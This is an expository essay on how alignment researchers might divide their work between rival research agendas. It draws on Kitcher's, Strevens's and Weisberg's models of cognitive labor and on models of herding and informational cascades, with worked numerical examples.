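# Division of cognitive labor in alignment research: should researchers work from their own models?

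## What researchers believe and what they work on

The division of cognitive labor is the distribution of a field's researchers across rival theories, methods or lines of work. Philip Kitcher named the subject in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), and philosophers of science have mostly studied it with older sciences such as chemistry and astronomy in mind. How to divide the work is also a question in AI alignment, the research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is and what would solve it, and each of them has to decide what to work on for the next few years.

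Suppose an alignment researcher is choosing between two research agendas, A and B. A research agenda is a sustained line of work with its own assumptions about what the problem is and what would solve it. For example, one agenda might be to decipher the internal computations of trained networks, and another to train models to help people check the work of other models. Based on her own reasoning, she thinks B has a 60% chance of being the best agenda available. But most of her colleagues, who know the arguments as well as she does, think poorly of B. After taking their views into account, she gives B a 20% chance and A an 80% chance. Should she work on B?

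### Two credences

The 60% is her independent impression, what she would believe from her own reasoning and evidence alone. The 20% is her all-things-considered credence, the probability she assigns after also considering what others believe and how reliable they are. She can hold both without contradiction. Similarly, a driver who remembers the turn as a left may sensibly turn right because his three passengers all remember it as a right, even though it still seems to him that the road goes left.

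Averaging is the simplest way to get from one figure to the other. Suppose four colleagues each give B 10% on a first reading, and she thinks all five people, including herself, are equally good judges. The average of her 60% and their four estimates of 10% is 20%. Philosophers call moving toward the views of peers who disagree with you conciliation, and they dispute how far you should move.

It matters which of the two figures she tells other people. Suppose a newcomer has also reached 60% alone and now averages his figure with those the other five give him. If all five report their impressions, he ends at about 27%. If the researcher reports her 20% instead, he ends at 20%, because he has counted the four colleagues' doubts twice, once from them and once through her. So she has good reason to report her impression and to label it as one, though this doesn't settle what she should work on.

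### Likeliest, neediest, best suited

People who argue about what alignment researchers should work on often conflate three questions: which agenda is most likely to succeed, where one more researcher would add the most, and where a particular researcher works best.

A researcher's credences bear most directly on which agenda is most likely to succeed, but they don't fully settle even that question. If she gives an agenda a 20% chance of being the best, its chance of success could still be good or tiny, and in a field with ten live agendas, 20% might be the highest credence she gives any of them.

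How much one more researcher adds to a project depends on how many people already work on it. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains this from the standpoint of a scientist new to a field. She knows how many people work on each project and how each project's chance of success grows with that number, so she can work out how much she would add to each by joining. Suppose that 200 people on agenda A have a 40% chance of success and one more would raise it by 0.05 percentage points, while two people on agenda B have a 4% chance and a third would raise it by one point. She would add twenty times more by joining B, even though A is ten times as likely to succeed. These figures are invented, and different ones could favor A. For example, a third person would add nothing to B if it yielded nothing until thirty people worked on it.

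The researcher may also be better suited to B, because she has her own model of it. If she favors A only because four colleagues do, she has their conclusion without the reasoning that led to it. Research consists largely of small decisions, such as which experiment to run next or which failure to take seriously, and their conclusion gives her little guidance on those. But people do come to understand agendas by working on them, and liking an idea is poor evidence of a talent for developing it.

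A researcher who reasons "A is more likely, so I work on A" ignores how many people already work on it and what she is good at. She might still make the right choice, but only if those considerations happen to favor A too.

### Kuhn's problem

The worry that researchers in a field can agree too much goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five standards by which scientists judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn held that scientists can share these standards and still rank the same theories differently. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely attempted, but the phlogiston theory could explain why metals are more alike than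 their ores. Chemists could reasonably differ over which success counted for more. Critics complained that this turned theory choice into mob psychology, but Kuhn thought that science needs the disagreement. If all scientists applied one rule to the same evidence, they would all change theory at the same moment, and nobody would be left to develop a rival. With a low threshold for changing, the whole field would drop the old theory before anyone had tried to repair it, and with a high one, nobody would work on the new theory for long enough to reach the threshold. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler, who had taken it up for reasons other than accuracy, revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death.

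Kitcher, who credits Kuhn with posing the problem, illustrates it with a numerical example. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If chemists always side with the better-supported theory, they will all accept phlogiston until they hear the result, and then all switch to Lavoisier's theory. Anyone in charge of the science would rather have some chemists on each side when the evidence is so evenly balanced, even if that meant having a few who judged the evidence badly.

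Kuhn argued that scientists weigh the standards for judging theories differently, so some of them work on each theory and the community spreads its risk. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, finds the idea already in the 1970 postscript to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and thinks it among his deepest and most neglected. But a field also has to agree on a theory eventually, and *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* examines why scientists who weigh the standards differently ever would. The usual reply is that arguments for one theory accumulate until everyone prefers it, however they weigh the standards. But arguments accumulate for the theories people work on, and an abandoned rival might have gained just as many if people had kept working on it. The paper proposes instead that scientists agree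 when one theory beats its competitors on every standard, as Newton's physics beat that of the Cartesians. That seems right for such cases, but the paper concedes that many choices are not like that, including the choice of Copernicus's system.

Kuhn warned that scientists who all applied one rule to the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. Deference can also produce this uniformity. If each of the five alignment researchers averages the same five impressions, they all arrive at 20% for B, including the one who began at 60%. If each then works on whichever agenda she now gives the highest probability, no one works on B.

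### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

One solution is to separate what researchers believe from what they work on. Kitcher takes this distinction from the philosopher Larry Laudan, whose *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. Pursuing a theory, method or agenda means working on it, whether or not one believes it is true or will succeed. Every chemist in 1787 could therefore have accepted the better-supported theory while some kept pursuing the other, and what matters to the community is how its members divide their work between the theories.

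Kitcher did not think the distinction was enough to remove the difficulty. It requires one rule for belief and another for work, and he asked why an individual scientist would adopt both. If her aim is to hold true beliefs, she should believe the better-supported theory, but she should also work on it, since work on a false theory is likely to lead to more falsehoods. She has reason to believe one theory and work on another only if she cares about what the whole community ends up knowing. Kitcher calls this an impersonal epistemic intention, as opposed to the personal intention of reaching the truth oneself. Scientists who share it could agree in advance that somebody may have to work on the inferior theory, and each would accept that the job might fall to her. He admits that this ideal of rationality is even more bloodless than the one historians and sociologists had been attacking.

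This kind of impersonal intention may be less cold in alignment research than in chemistry. A researcher who wants AI systems to be safe, and does not much mind who makes them safe, already has it. She may not have it strongly enough to spend five years on an agenda she expects to fail, but that does not affect the logic of the argument.

In Kuhn's account, scientists work on different theories because their judgments differ. Kitcher, by contrast, thinks this division of work is worth having even where it would be reasonable for everyone to agree that one theory is inferior, so scientists could in principle agree completely and still divide the work.

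### Three answers

What, then, should the researcher with the 60% and the 20% do?

She could choose her work by her own impression and go to B. She knows her reasons in detail, can tell what would count against them, and can act on them without first finding out what everyone else is doing. If her colleagues do the same, their work will be as varied as their honest judgments, and the field will keep several agendas alive without anyone planning it. This is close to Kuhn's picture. She doesn't have to believe the 60% to work this way, since she can use it to choose her project and still bet money at 20%.

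Alternatively, she could defer in both belief and work, and work on A. Her 20% already includes her own reasoning, at the weight she thinks it deserves, so choosing by the 60% would mean using a number she believes is wrong. If her colleagues really are as able as she is and she alone favors an agenda, she has probably made a mistake that they have seen, and she may need years to discover it. Deference also concentrates effort, which a field needs if an agenda produces results only once enough people have joined it.

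Finally, she could defer to her colleagues' beliefs but choose her work by what the field lacks. She fully accepts the 20% and then asks where one more person would make the most difference. An agenda with a 20% chance of being the best and nobody working on it may well be a better use of her time than one that already has many researchers. She doesn't need to disagree with her colleagues to choose this way, but she does need to know who is working on what and roughly how much each agenda would gain from more researchers.

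While nobody else is working on B, a researcher may choose it because her own impression favors it or because the field neglects it, and an onlooker could not tell which. If a funder then hires fifty people to work on B, the researcher who follows her own impression stays. The one who works on what the field neglects may leave, perhaps for some agenda C that neither she nor her colleagues rate highly. The one who always defers to her colleagues has been working on A throughout, and she switches only when their opinion changes.

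### What a simplified model can test

Philosophers and economists model a small community of researchers, give its members different rules for choosing their work, and compare the outcomes. They use models because nobody can rerun the history of a science to compare deferential researchers with stubborn ones. Kitcher works out how chemists should divide themselves between two methods. Other modelers treat research as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown success rates, where one learns about an option only by trying it.

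Such a model is good for refuting general claims. One consistent example, even an artificial one, is enough to disprove the claim that a field always does best when each member works on whatever the evidence favors. Models also reveal conditions that are easy to miss in prose. For example, an argument that researchers should spread out may depend on diminishing returns, and a reader who knows this can check whether returns diminish in the field she cares about.

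A model cannot establish that a real field meets its conditions, or how large the effect would be there. Weisberg is frank about what three families of models leave out:

- Models of marginal contribution, Kitcher's among them, start from a fixed list of projects, and every scientist in them knows each project's prospects and what all the others are doing.
- Network models drop the assumption that everyone sees everything. Their makers still fix the hypotheses and the lines of communication in advance, and the scientists differ only in whom they hear from.
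- Landscape models, which Weisberg developed with Ryan Muldoon, let scientists explore ground they do not know. To make that tractable, the modelers squeeze what might be hundreds of dimensions of a research approach into two, and they assume that anyone who adopts an approach finds whatever there is to find in it.

*Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* notes that Kitcher himself, in later work, urged caution about results that rest on idealizations.

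One of Kitcher's simplifications is that his chemists can recognize a correct answer as soon as a method produces it. This fits alignment especially poorly, because a technique that works on present systems may fail on more capable ones, and its developers could believe for years that they had succeeded. Where nobody can tell a success from a failure, spreading researchers over many agendas helps the field less than it does in the model, and some of those researchers would do more good by checking the others' results.

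## Kitcher's chemists and the choice between two methods

Kitcher tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray crystallography photographs and use them to rule out bonding patterns, or they can guess at structures and build tinker-toy models of them. Everybody agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with the photographs. The chemists are all rational, so they all use the photographs and never find the structure, which only model building could have revealed. The story resembles the search for the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick found in 1953 by building models, though they also relied on other people's X-ray photographs.

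How many of the chemists should have built models? The answer takes a little calculus.

### The best split

Call crystallography method I and model building method II, and suppose that N chemists are available. If n of them work on a method, its chance of producing the structure is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited labor, and k measures how quickly the chance of success approaches p as workers are added. Each additional worker closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so each adds less than the one before. Kitcher calls the function relating workers to chance of success a return function. The two methods have the same k, but method I's ceiling, p₁, is higher than method II's, p₂.

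He also assumes that at most one of the methods can work. The two chances then simply add up, and a field with n chemists on method I and the other N − n on method II finds the structure with probability

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

To find the best n, start with everybody on method I and move chemists across one at a time. A move helps as long as the chemist adds more to method II than she takes away from method I. At the best split the two amounts are equal, which means that

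p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

This is easier to read as N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. Method I gets half the field plus a bonus for its higher ceiling. The bonus doesn't depend on N, so the larger the field, the closer the best split comes to half and half. If the bonus is so big that n reaches N, everyone should work on method I. The field should therefore divide only if

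ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

The case for dividing the workforce is stronger when there are many workers, when each method's chance of success rises quickly as workers are added, and when the methods' ceilings are close together. A short deadline weakens the case because each worker has less time to make progress, which is equivalent to a smaller k.

### Twenty workers

Kitcher uses only symbols, so the figures in this example are not his. Let N = 20, k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. With these values, each new worker closes about 18% of a method's remaining gap, and there is a 10% chance that neither method could ever work.

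If all twenty work on method I, the field's chance of success is 0.589, already close to the method's ceiling. The twentieth worker adds only about a quarter of a percentage point there, but would add 5.4 points working alone on method II. The formula gives n = 11.7, so the best split in whole workers is 12 on method I and 8 on method II, which gives a chance of 0.785. Even if method II had a ceiling of 2%, moving one of the twenty to it would raise the field's chance of success.

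Much of this gain depends on the assumption that at most one method can work. If the methods instead succeed or fail independently and the field needs only one success, the best split is 13 and 7, which gives a 0.656 chance of success. Kitcher writes that dropping the assumption leaves his conclusions qualitatively the same. Dividing does still help in this example, but the benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 7.

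Without direction, the chemists wouldn't split 12 and 8 if each only wanted to be using the method that finds the answer. A chemist who ignores her colleagues would choose method I, because working alone she would have a 10.9% chance of success with it and a 5.4% chance with method II. One who knows where her colleagues are would choose the method more likely to succeed once she has joined it, and having more chemists on method I raises its chance of success. Either way, all twenty end up on method I.

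Kitcher then imagines chemists who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning, so a chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all twenty on method I, each has a 2.9% chance. The first to switch to method II would have a 5.4% chance, so chemists start to switch. They stop at 15 and 5, where nobody can improve her chance by moving, and the field succeeds with probability 0.760. (Kitcher's shortcut for finding this split, p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), would give about 13 and 7, but it requires a larger k.) Too few people choose method II, but the field still does much better here when chemists want the prize than when they want to be on the right method. Kitcher suggests that scientific institutions might exploit motives such as ambition, which people usually think of as interfering with science.

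### Following private impressions

Scientists might divide themselves between methods even without a prize. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reply to Kitcher that scientists often disagree about which method is likelier to work, and that this alone might keep them on different ones.

Suppose that each of the twenty chemists independently forms a noisy impression of the two methods and works on whichever looks better to her. If each has a 90% chance of favoring method I, the expected split is 18 and 2, which gives about 0.68. If each has a 60% chance, the expected split is 12 and 8, which happens to be the optimum.

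| How the workers choose | Method I | Method II | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 0.589 |
| Own impressions, 90% favor method I | 18 | 2 | 0.683 |
| Prize shared equally | 15 | 5 | 0.760 |
| Own impressions, 60% favor method I | 12 | 8 | 0.785 |
| Coin tosses | 10 | 10 | 0.778 |

The rows for impressions and coin tosses use the expected split. In practice the split would vary by chance, which lowers the average to 0.675 for the 90% group, 0.773 for the 60% group and 0.765 for the coin tossers.

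Method I is better, so the 90% group are the better judges, yet they do worse. The coin tossers know nothing about which method is better and do about as well as anyone. Disagreement helps the field here, whatever causes it. Private impressions produce a spread, but nothing ensures that it is the right one. For example, if the methods responded more slowly, with a k of 0.05, the best split would be 17 and 3, but the 60% group would still divide 12 and 8.

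The impressions also have to be independent. If all twenty chemists had the same teachers and picked up the same mistaken preference for method II, the field's chance would be 0.295. Viola also notes this danger and thinks motives other than the search for truth might then save the field from disaster.

### Methods that need a critical mass

So far the first workers have always added the most. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly until enough people have joined, then quickly, then slowly again as they fill up. Suppose that M workers bring a method to its ceiling. With n workers, and x standing for n/M, its chance of success is

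p(3x² − 2x³)

until x reaches 1, and p from then on. On a graph this makes an S-shaped curve. If M is no more than half the field, both methods can be fully staffed, and they should be. If M is larger than that but smaller than the field, some people should still work on method II, even though this leaves method I short of its ceiling. Once a method needs the whole field or more, everyone should work on method I.

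If the ceilings stay at 0.6 and 0.3 and M is 6, any split with at least six people on each method gives the field a 0.9 chance of success, compared with 0.6 if everyone stays on method I. But prize-seekers who all start on method I will stay there, because each has a 3% chance of the prize and anyone who switched alone would have 2.2%. If two switched together, each would have a 3.9% chance, and others would then gain by following them until both methods were fully staffed.

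This is why Kitcher has whole laboratories switch together. When a laboratory's director changes method, the graduate students have to switch too, and the group may be large enough to make the new method worthwhile. He compares laboratories to fiefdoms and concludes that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible.

A chemist who cared only about the field's success would switch to method II even if nobody joined her. Method I has twenty people and needs only six, so her leaving doesn't weaken it, and she adds 2.2 points to method II. Chemists who follow their own impressions wouldn't be stuck on method I either, but they can easily spread themselves too thin. If M is 20, each method needs the whole field. Putting everyone on method I still gives 0.6, but the split of 12 and 8, which was best under the first return function, gives only 0.49.

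### Believing one theory and working on another

Kitcher thinks that someone who only wants true beliefs should work on the theory she believes. In the example, a chemist on her own should also choose method I, since she is twice as likely to succeed with it. What is rational for her differs from what is best for the field only when she has colleagues. With the first return function, the two differ once the field has five members, because the field then does best with one of them on method II.

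The argument is less secure than it looks. Suppose a lone chemist has twenty years and each year counts as one worker. She should then give method I twelve years and method II eight, even though she believes throughout that method I is more promising. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by weighing its cognitive benefits against its cognitive costs, and on such an account a long shot can be worth trying because it takes little effort. So even a person who cares nothing for the community can have reason to work on something she thinks is probably wrong. In a community she has a further reason, because other people are already doing the obvious work.

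Kitcher also has a version of the model for rival theories, exactly one of which is true. Everyone gives the first theory probability q₁ and the second q₂. If the whole field works on one theory, it gains u₁ when the theory is true and loses u₁ when it is false. If the field divides and gives both theories a fair trial, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability p. Otherwise it gains nothing. Dividing is better when

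p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

With the 0.51 and 0.49 of Kitcher's phlogiston example, the right-hand side is only 0.02u₁, so dividing is almost always better. If the alignment researcher and all her colleagues give agenda A 80% and agenda B 20%, the right-hand side is 0.6u₁. Since u₂ is smaller than u₁, dividing can't be better unless p is above 0.6. If p is 0.7, a success reached by dividing must be worth at least 86% of one reached by concentrating for dividing to be the better choice. The comparison is slightly unfair to dividing, because in this model a field that concentrates on the true theory is certain to succeed, while a divided field succeeds only with probability p. The case for dividing still weakens as agreement on one theory gets stronger.

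If every scientist wants to be remembered as an early champion of the winning theory, they will divide themselves in proportion to each theory's probability. With 80% for A and 20% for B, 16 of 20 scientists would work on A and 4 on B, even though all 20 believe A is the better agenda.

### The priority rule

In Kitcher's model, everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. In science, the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this priority rule as a way to distribute effort among research programs so that society benefits most. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Once one group has published the structure of a molecule, for example, society gains little when another group finds it again.

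Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists for how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the first version of the twenty-worker example, Marge produces the best split, 12 and 8, because it rewards each worker for exactly what she adds. But when both methods could succeed and a second success was worth nothing, the best split was 13 and 7, because method I succeeds more often and a success on method II is therefore more likely to be redundant. Since the priority rule, unlike Marge, doesn't reward redundant successes, it sends more people to the project with the better prospects. Strevens argues that this brings the field closer to the optimum.

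The rule may also affect how carefully people work, which a return function that only counts workers leaves out. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists who decide how long to let a project mature before publishing. Waiting improves the work but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The projects with the most potential attract the most entrants, so the model predicts these will be the most rushed and the lowest in quality. They test this with data from structural biology. A field could have the right number of people on each project and still get worse research.

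### What the workers have to know

The scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models can compare their expected rewards only because they know which project each colleague works on and what each project's return function is. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, built computer simulations that let them remove this knowledge.

They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a grid on which distance represented how readily two scientists communicate. Each could see only the colleagues within a fixed radius. The scientists chose between two projects and were rewarded under the Marge scheme. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. At a radius of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone, and most worked on the harder project, as they should have. At a radius of 12, most worked on the easier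 one. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder one.

This happened because the scientists assumed the colleagues they could see were the whole field. The easier project looked nearly empty to them, so they overestimated how much they would add to it. Real researchers know that there are people they haven't met, so the complete collapse is probably exaggerated. But Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that researchers could correct the error by extrapolating from the people they know. Most of those people do similar work, and few researchers know how many people are in the field.

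In a second test, the scientists could see where everyone was working but disagreed about how easy each project was, though their beliefs were correct on average. As disagreement grew, the share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1% to 7%, and it reached almost 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Most errors put too many people on the easier project, though in a field of 50 scientists about 17% went wrong in the other direction. For the large field, 7% is not much given that the standard deviation of the scientists' beliefs was by then as large as the true value for one of the projects, and not knowing where others were working did far more damage.

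Muldoon and Weisberg then combined the two handicaps. Scientists with a fairly wide view of the field did worse than with either handicap alone. When their view was narrow, disagreement helped, because some of them overestimated how easy the harder project was and worked on it. Muldoon and Weisberg dismiss this as two distortions canceling out. That's fair, but the 60% group in the twenty-worker example also did well by luck. When people can't see what a field lacks, disagreement may still keep somebody on the neglected project.

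They also question whether there is any return function to know. A method either can work or it can't, and phlogiston chemistry never had a chance of explaining combustion correctly. A ceiling of 0.6 can then only express somebody's uncertainty, which will vary from person to person. Kitcher's partial answer is that his probabilities are relative to what the community knows, such as how often each method has worked on similar molecules. Chemists may have a record like that, but alignment researchers who work on techniques for AI systems that nobody has built yet do not.

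If scientists already crowd onto the more promising project, the priority rule will make the crowding worse. Muldoon and Weisberg think it could leave nobody on the other project. They conclude that Strevens has not shown that the rule is desirable for real science.

Viola criticizes Kitcher for leaving out funders, who may see more of a field than its researchers do. But funders can also concentrate a field on one approach. The European Commission put an enormous sum into the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the brain from single neurons upward, and in 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it had allocated the money. Viola adds that changing methods takes time and retraining, so a field is easiest to divide when it trains and hires people.

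### More than one standard of success

A prize can spread scientists across methods only if they agree on what would win it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that many fields contain several standards, each defining which problems are important and what counts as solving them. Scientists who share a standard compete with one another, as Kitcher's chemists do. But they also benefit when more people adopt their standard, because their problems then seem more important and bring more recognition and funding. A popular standard therefore attracts more scientists, whereas a crowded method in Kitcher's model deters them. De Langhe and Greiff treat his model as the special case of a field with one standard.

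In their simulation, 1,000 scientists repeatedly choose among five clusters of work, each with its own standard. Each scientist chooses the cluster with the highest score, which is her own preference for it (a random number between 0 and 1) plus a constant, c, times the cluster's share of the field's output. When c is zero, everyone follows her own preference and the clusters stay about equal in size. As c rises, whichever cluster happens to start ahead gains a larger lead, though nothing in the model makes it better than the others, and when c is 1 or more, all the scientists eventually work in it.

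When scientists come to prefer the clusters they have worked in, a field with c at 1 takes about 390 to 520 rounds to settle on one cluster, instead of 66. If c is below 1 and new scientists replace those who die, no cluster ever attracts the whole field, and the leading one eventually loses its lead.

De Langhe and Greiff borrow the idea of increasing returns from industries such as software and don't measure c in any science, so we can't use their model to estimate how likely a real field is to get stuck. Their objection still applies to alignment if researchers who decipher the internal computations of networks and researchers who train models to check other models would not accept the same result as a success. The two groups would then have no common prize to compete for, and each might do better to recruit people to its own standard.

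*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) combines the two forces. In it, a theory becomes more rewarding as more people work on it at the same time, but less rewarding as finished work on it piles up. Scientists can also start new theories, whereas Kitcher's and Strevens's scientists can only choose among existing ones. The result is a cycle in which scientists crowd onto a theory, use up its rewards and move on to new ones.

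### What survives

These objections don't affect the calculation of the best split, because it doesn't depend on what the workers know or why they chose their methods. If each additional worker adds less to a method than the one before, a field can do better when some of its members work on a method that everyone in the field thinks is worse. But the objections do undermine the hope that scientists who compete for credit will divide themselves well without anyone's help.

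But a field may not need to divide itself very precisely. In the first version of the twenty-worker example, putting anywhere from 9 to 14 people on method I gives a chance of success within two percentage points of the best. The first five people to leave method I bring 87% of the possible gain. A chemist could tell that joining method II would help if she knew that hardly anyone was working on it and that a few people could make progress. Kitcher treats his exact probabilities as idealized versions of rough judgments like these.

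The second judgment is harder. The alignment researcher can probably find out that nobody is working on B, but she also needs to know whether three people could make progress on it or whether it would take thirty. She can't work that out from the 60% she gives B on her own reasoning, or from the 20% she gives it after considering her colleagues' views.

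## Herding when researchers follow one another's choices

A researcher who can't estimate how far a few people would get on agenda B can still look at what other researchers have chosen to work on. If nearly all of them work on A, they may know something she doesn't. Two papers from 1992 explain how a group of sensible people can all reason this way and end up wrong.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, mentions academics who choose "hot" topics, but his main example is a hundred people choosing, one at a time, between two neighboring restaurants. Everyone knows beforehand that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better than restaurant B, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favored A. That cancels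 her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this phenomenon an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice, given what she has seen others do, no longer depends on her own information. They give the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper. He has good reason to lean toward rejecting it too, and his rejection then influences the next referee.

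### Two matching choices

Suppose researchers choose one at a time between agendas A and B, which are equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each researcher forms an independent impression that has a 70% chance of favoring the better agenda. She can see earlier researchers' choices but not their impressions.

Ana goes first. She follows her impression, so everyone can tell what it was.

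Ben chooses next. If his impression agrees with Ana's choice, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ana and Ben both chose A, and it is Chloe's turn. She knows that Ana's impression favored A and that Ben's probably did, though he may have tossed a coin. If A is the better agenda, the chance that both would choose it is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595. If B is better, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195. Before considering her own impression, she should give A a probability of 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. If her impression favors B, this falls only to 57%, so she should still choose A.

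Dev chooses after Chloe. He knows she would have chosen A whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. He chooses A too, as does everyone after him.

If Ana and Ben choose differently, their impressions cancel out, and Chloe starts afresh as if she were first. After two people there is a 59.5% chance that a cascade on the better agenda has begun, a 19.5% chance of a cascade on the worse one, and a 21% chance of neither. Each new pair faces the same odds until a cascade begins, and after ten people the chance that none has begun is only 0.04%. With p for the chance that an impression is right, the group ends in the right cascade with probability

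p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The chance that a pair both choose correctly is p(p + 1)/2. Dividing this by 1 − p + p², the chance that the pair agree, gives the chance that a pair who agree are correct. At p = 0.7 this is 0.753, so a field of a thousand people gets it wrong about a quarter of the time.

If 21 researchers instead each shared their own impression and went with the majority, they would be right 97.4% of the time. Even three would be right 78.4% of the time, more often than the endless queue of researchers following one another's choices.

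Ben's coin flip causes some of the wrong cascades. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues give a formula for other tie-breaking rules. People can follow their own impression whenever the evidence is balanced without lowering their own chance of being right. If they always do, the group ends in the right cascade 84.5% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance of being right |
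|---|---|
| One person, from her own impression | 70% |
| A long queue, ties broken by a coin | 75.3% |
| A majority of three impressions | 78.4% |
| A long queue, ties broken by one's own impression | 84.5% |
| A majority of 21 impressions | 97.4% |

### Good for the chooser, bad for those behind her

Chloe's all-things-considered credence in A is 57%, so choosing A is best for her. If she followed her own impression and chose B, she would be right only 43% of the time. But when she chooses A, Dev and everyone after him can't learn her impression from her choice. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality.

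When an early researcher follows others instead of her own impression, later researchers lose far more than she gains. Suppose that the first 21 of 100 researchers choose by their own impressions, without seeing one another's choices, and the other 79 follow the majority of those 21. On average, about 92 of the 100 choose correctly, compared with 75 when each researcher sees all earlier choices. None of the first 21 lowers her chance of choosing correctly by more than about five percentage points. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their places in the queue may all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

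He also describes a version that is closer to research. There are countless options, only one of which works, and some people have a clue to which it is. Once everyone has chosen, they test every option that anyone picked, so the group succeeds if even one person chose correctly. If people choose without seeing each other's choices, a large enough group is almost certain to include someone who picks the option that works. If they can see earlier choices, the chance that nobody picks it doesn't shrink to zero as the group grows, and when clues are rarely correct, the group will almost certainly fail.

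A prominent researcher can make matters worse by going first. Suppose her impressions are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The next person should defer to her even if his own impression disagrees, so a cascade begins immediately and everyone is right 71% of the time. If she is right only 69% of the time, the next person follows his own impression, those after him learn something from his choice, and people much later in the sequence are right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a group might do better if its best-informed members chose last, though they admit it is hard to see how that order would arise.

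The argument also applies to real researchers, who don't stand in a queue. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that it is enough for people to choose at different times and see how many have chosen each option. A newcomer who knows only that 200 people work on A and two on B is in much the same position as Dev. If the 200 followed one another, their number is little better as evidence than the choices of the first two, and a newcomer who counted them as 200 separate judgments would be badly overconfident.

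Researchers learn from one another's published results as well as from their choices of project. But shared results can also mislead a field, in a different way that philosophers study with bandit models.

### Publishing the impression instead

The researcher from the opening example could work on A and tell everyone that her own reasoning gave B 60%. Her colleagues then wouldn't have to infer this from her choice of work. I think this is the best objection to the idea that she must work on B for their sake.

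*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares groups that see only earlier choices with groups that also see the private information behind them. When people see the private information too, evidence keeps accumulating and everyone eventually settles on the better option.

Publishing even a few private impressions helps. In a numerical example from the 1992 paper, private signals are right 75% of the time, and without any publication the thousandth person is in the right cascade with probability 0.81. This rises to 0.86 if on average one signal per thousand people becomes public, and to 0.98 if ten do. Cascades break easily because they rest on so little information. When everyone after Chloe chooses A, a single published impression in favor of B is enough to make the next person use her own impression again, even if hundreds have already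 chosen A.

Choices are a poor way to communicate impressions in any case, since some people who join B do so only because it is neglected.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest, however, that actions may be more credible evidence than published estimates, because a researcher risks nothing by stating 60%, while spending five years on B shows that she means it. They also show that a noisy public signal released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because early choosers then reveal less about what they know. A field could avoid this by collecting everyone's impressions privately and releasing them together.

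More importantly, people can learn from publications which agenda is better, but publication doesn't lead anyone to work on the other one. In the open groups, too, everyone ends up making the same choice. That is ideal if the only aim is to pick the better option, but Kitcher's chemists did best when some of them worked on the worse method. Having everyone make the same choice is also risky if the better option can change. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, find that a group learns more slowly that circumstances have changed when everyone takes the best current action. In their model, the best networks combine a large, closely connected group with smaller communities that choose differently and communicate with it only slowly.

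### The use of overconfident people

Some people ignore the herd because they overrate their own judgment. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfidence can persist because overconfident people, whom they call entrepreneurs, act on their private information and so reveal it to a group that otherwise mostly herds. These entrepreneurs also make more mistakes and die more often.

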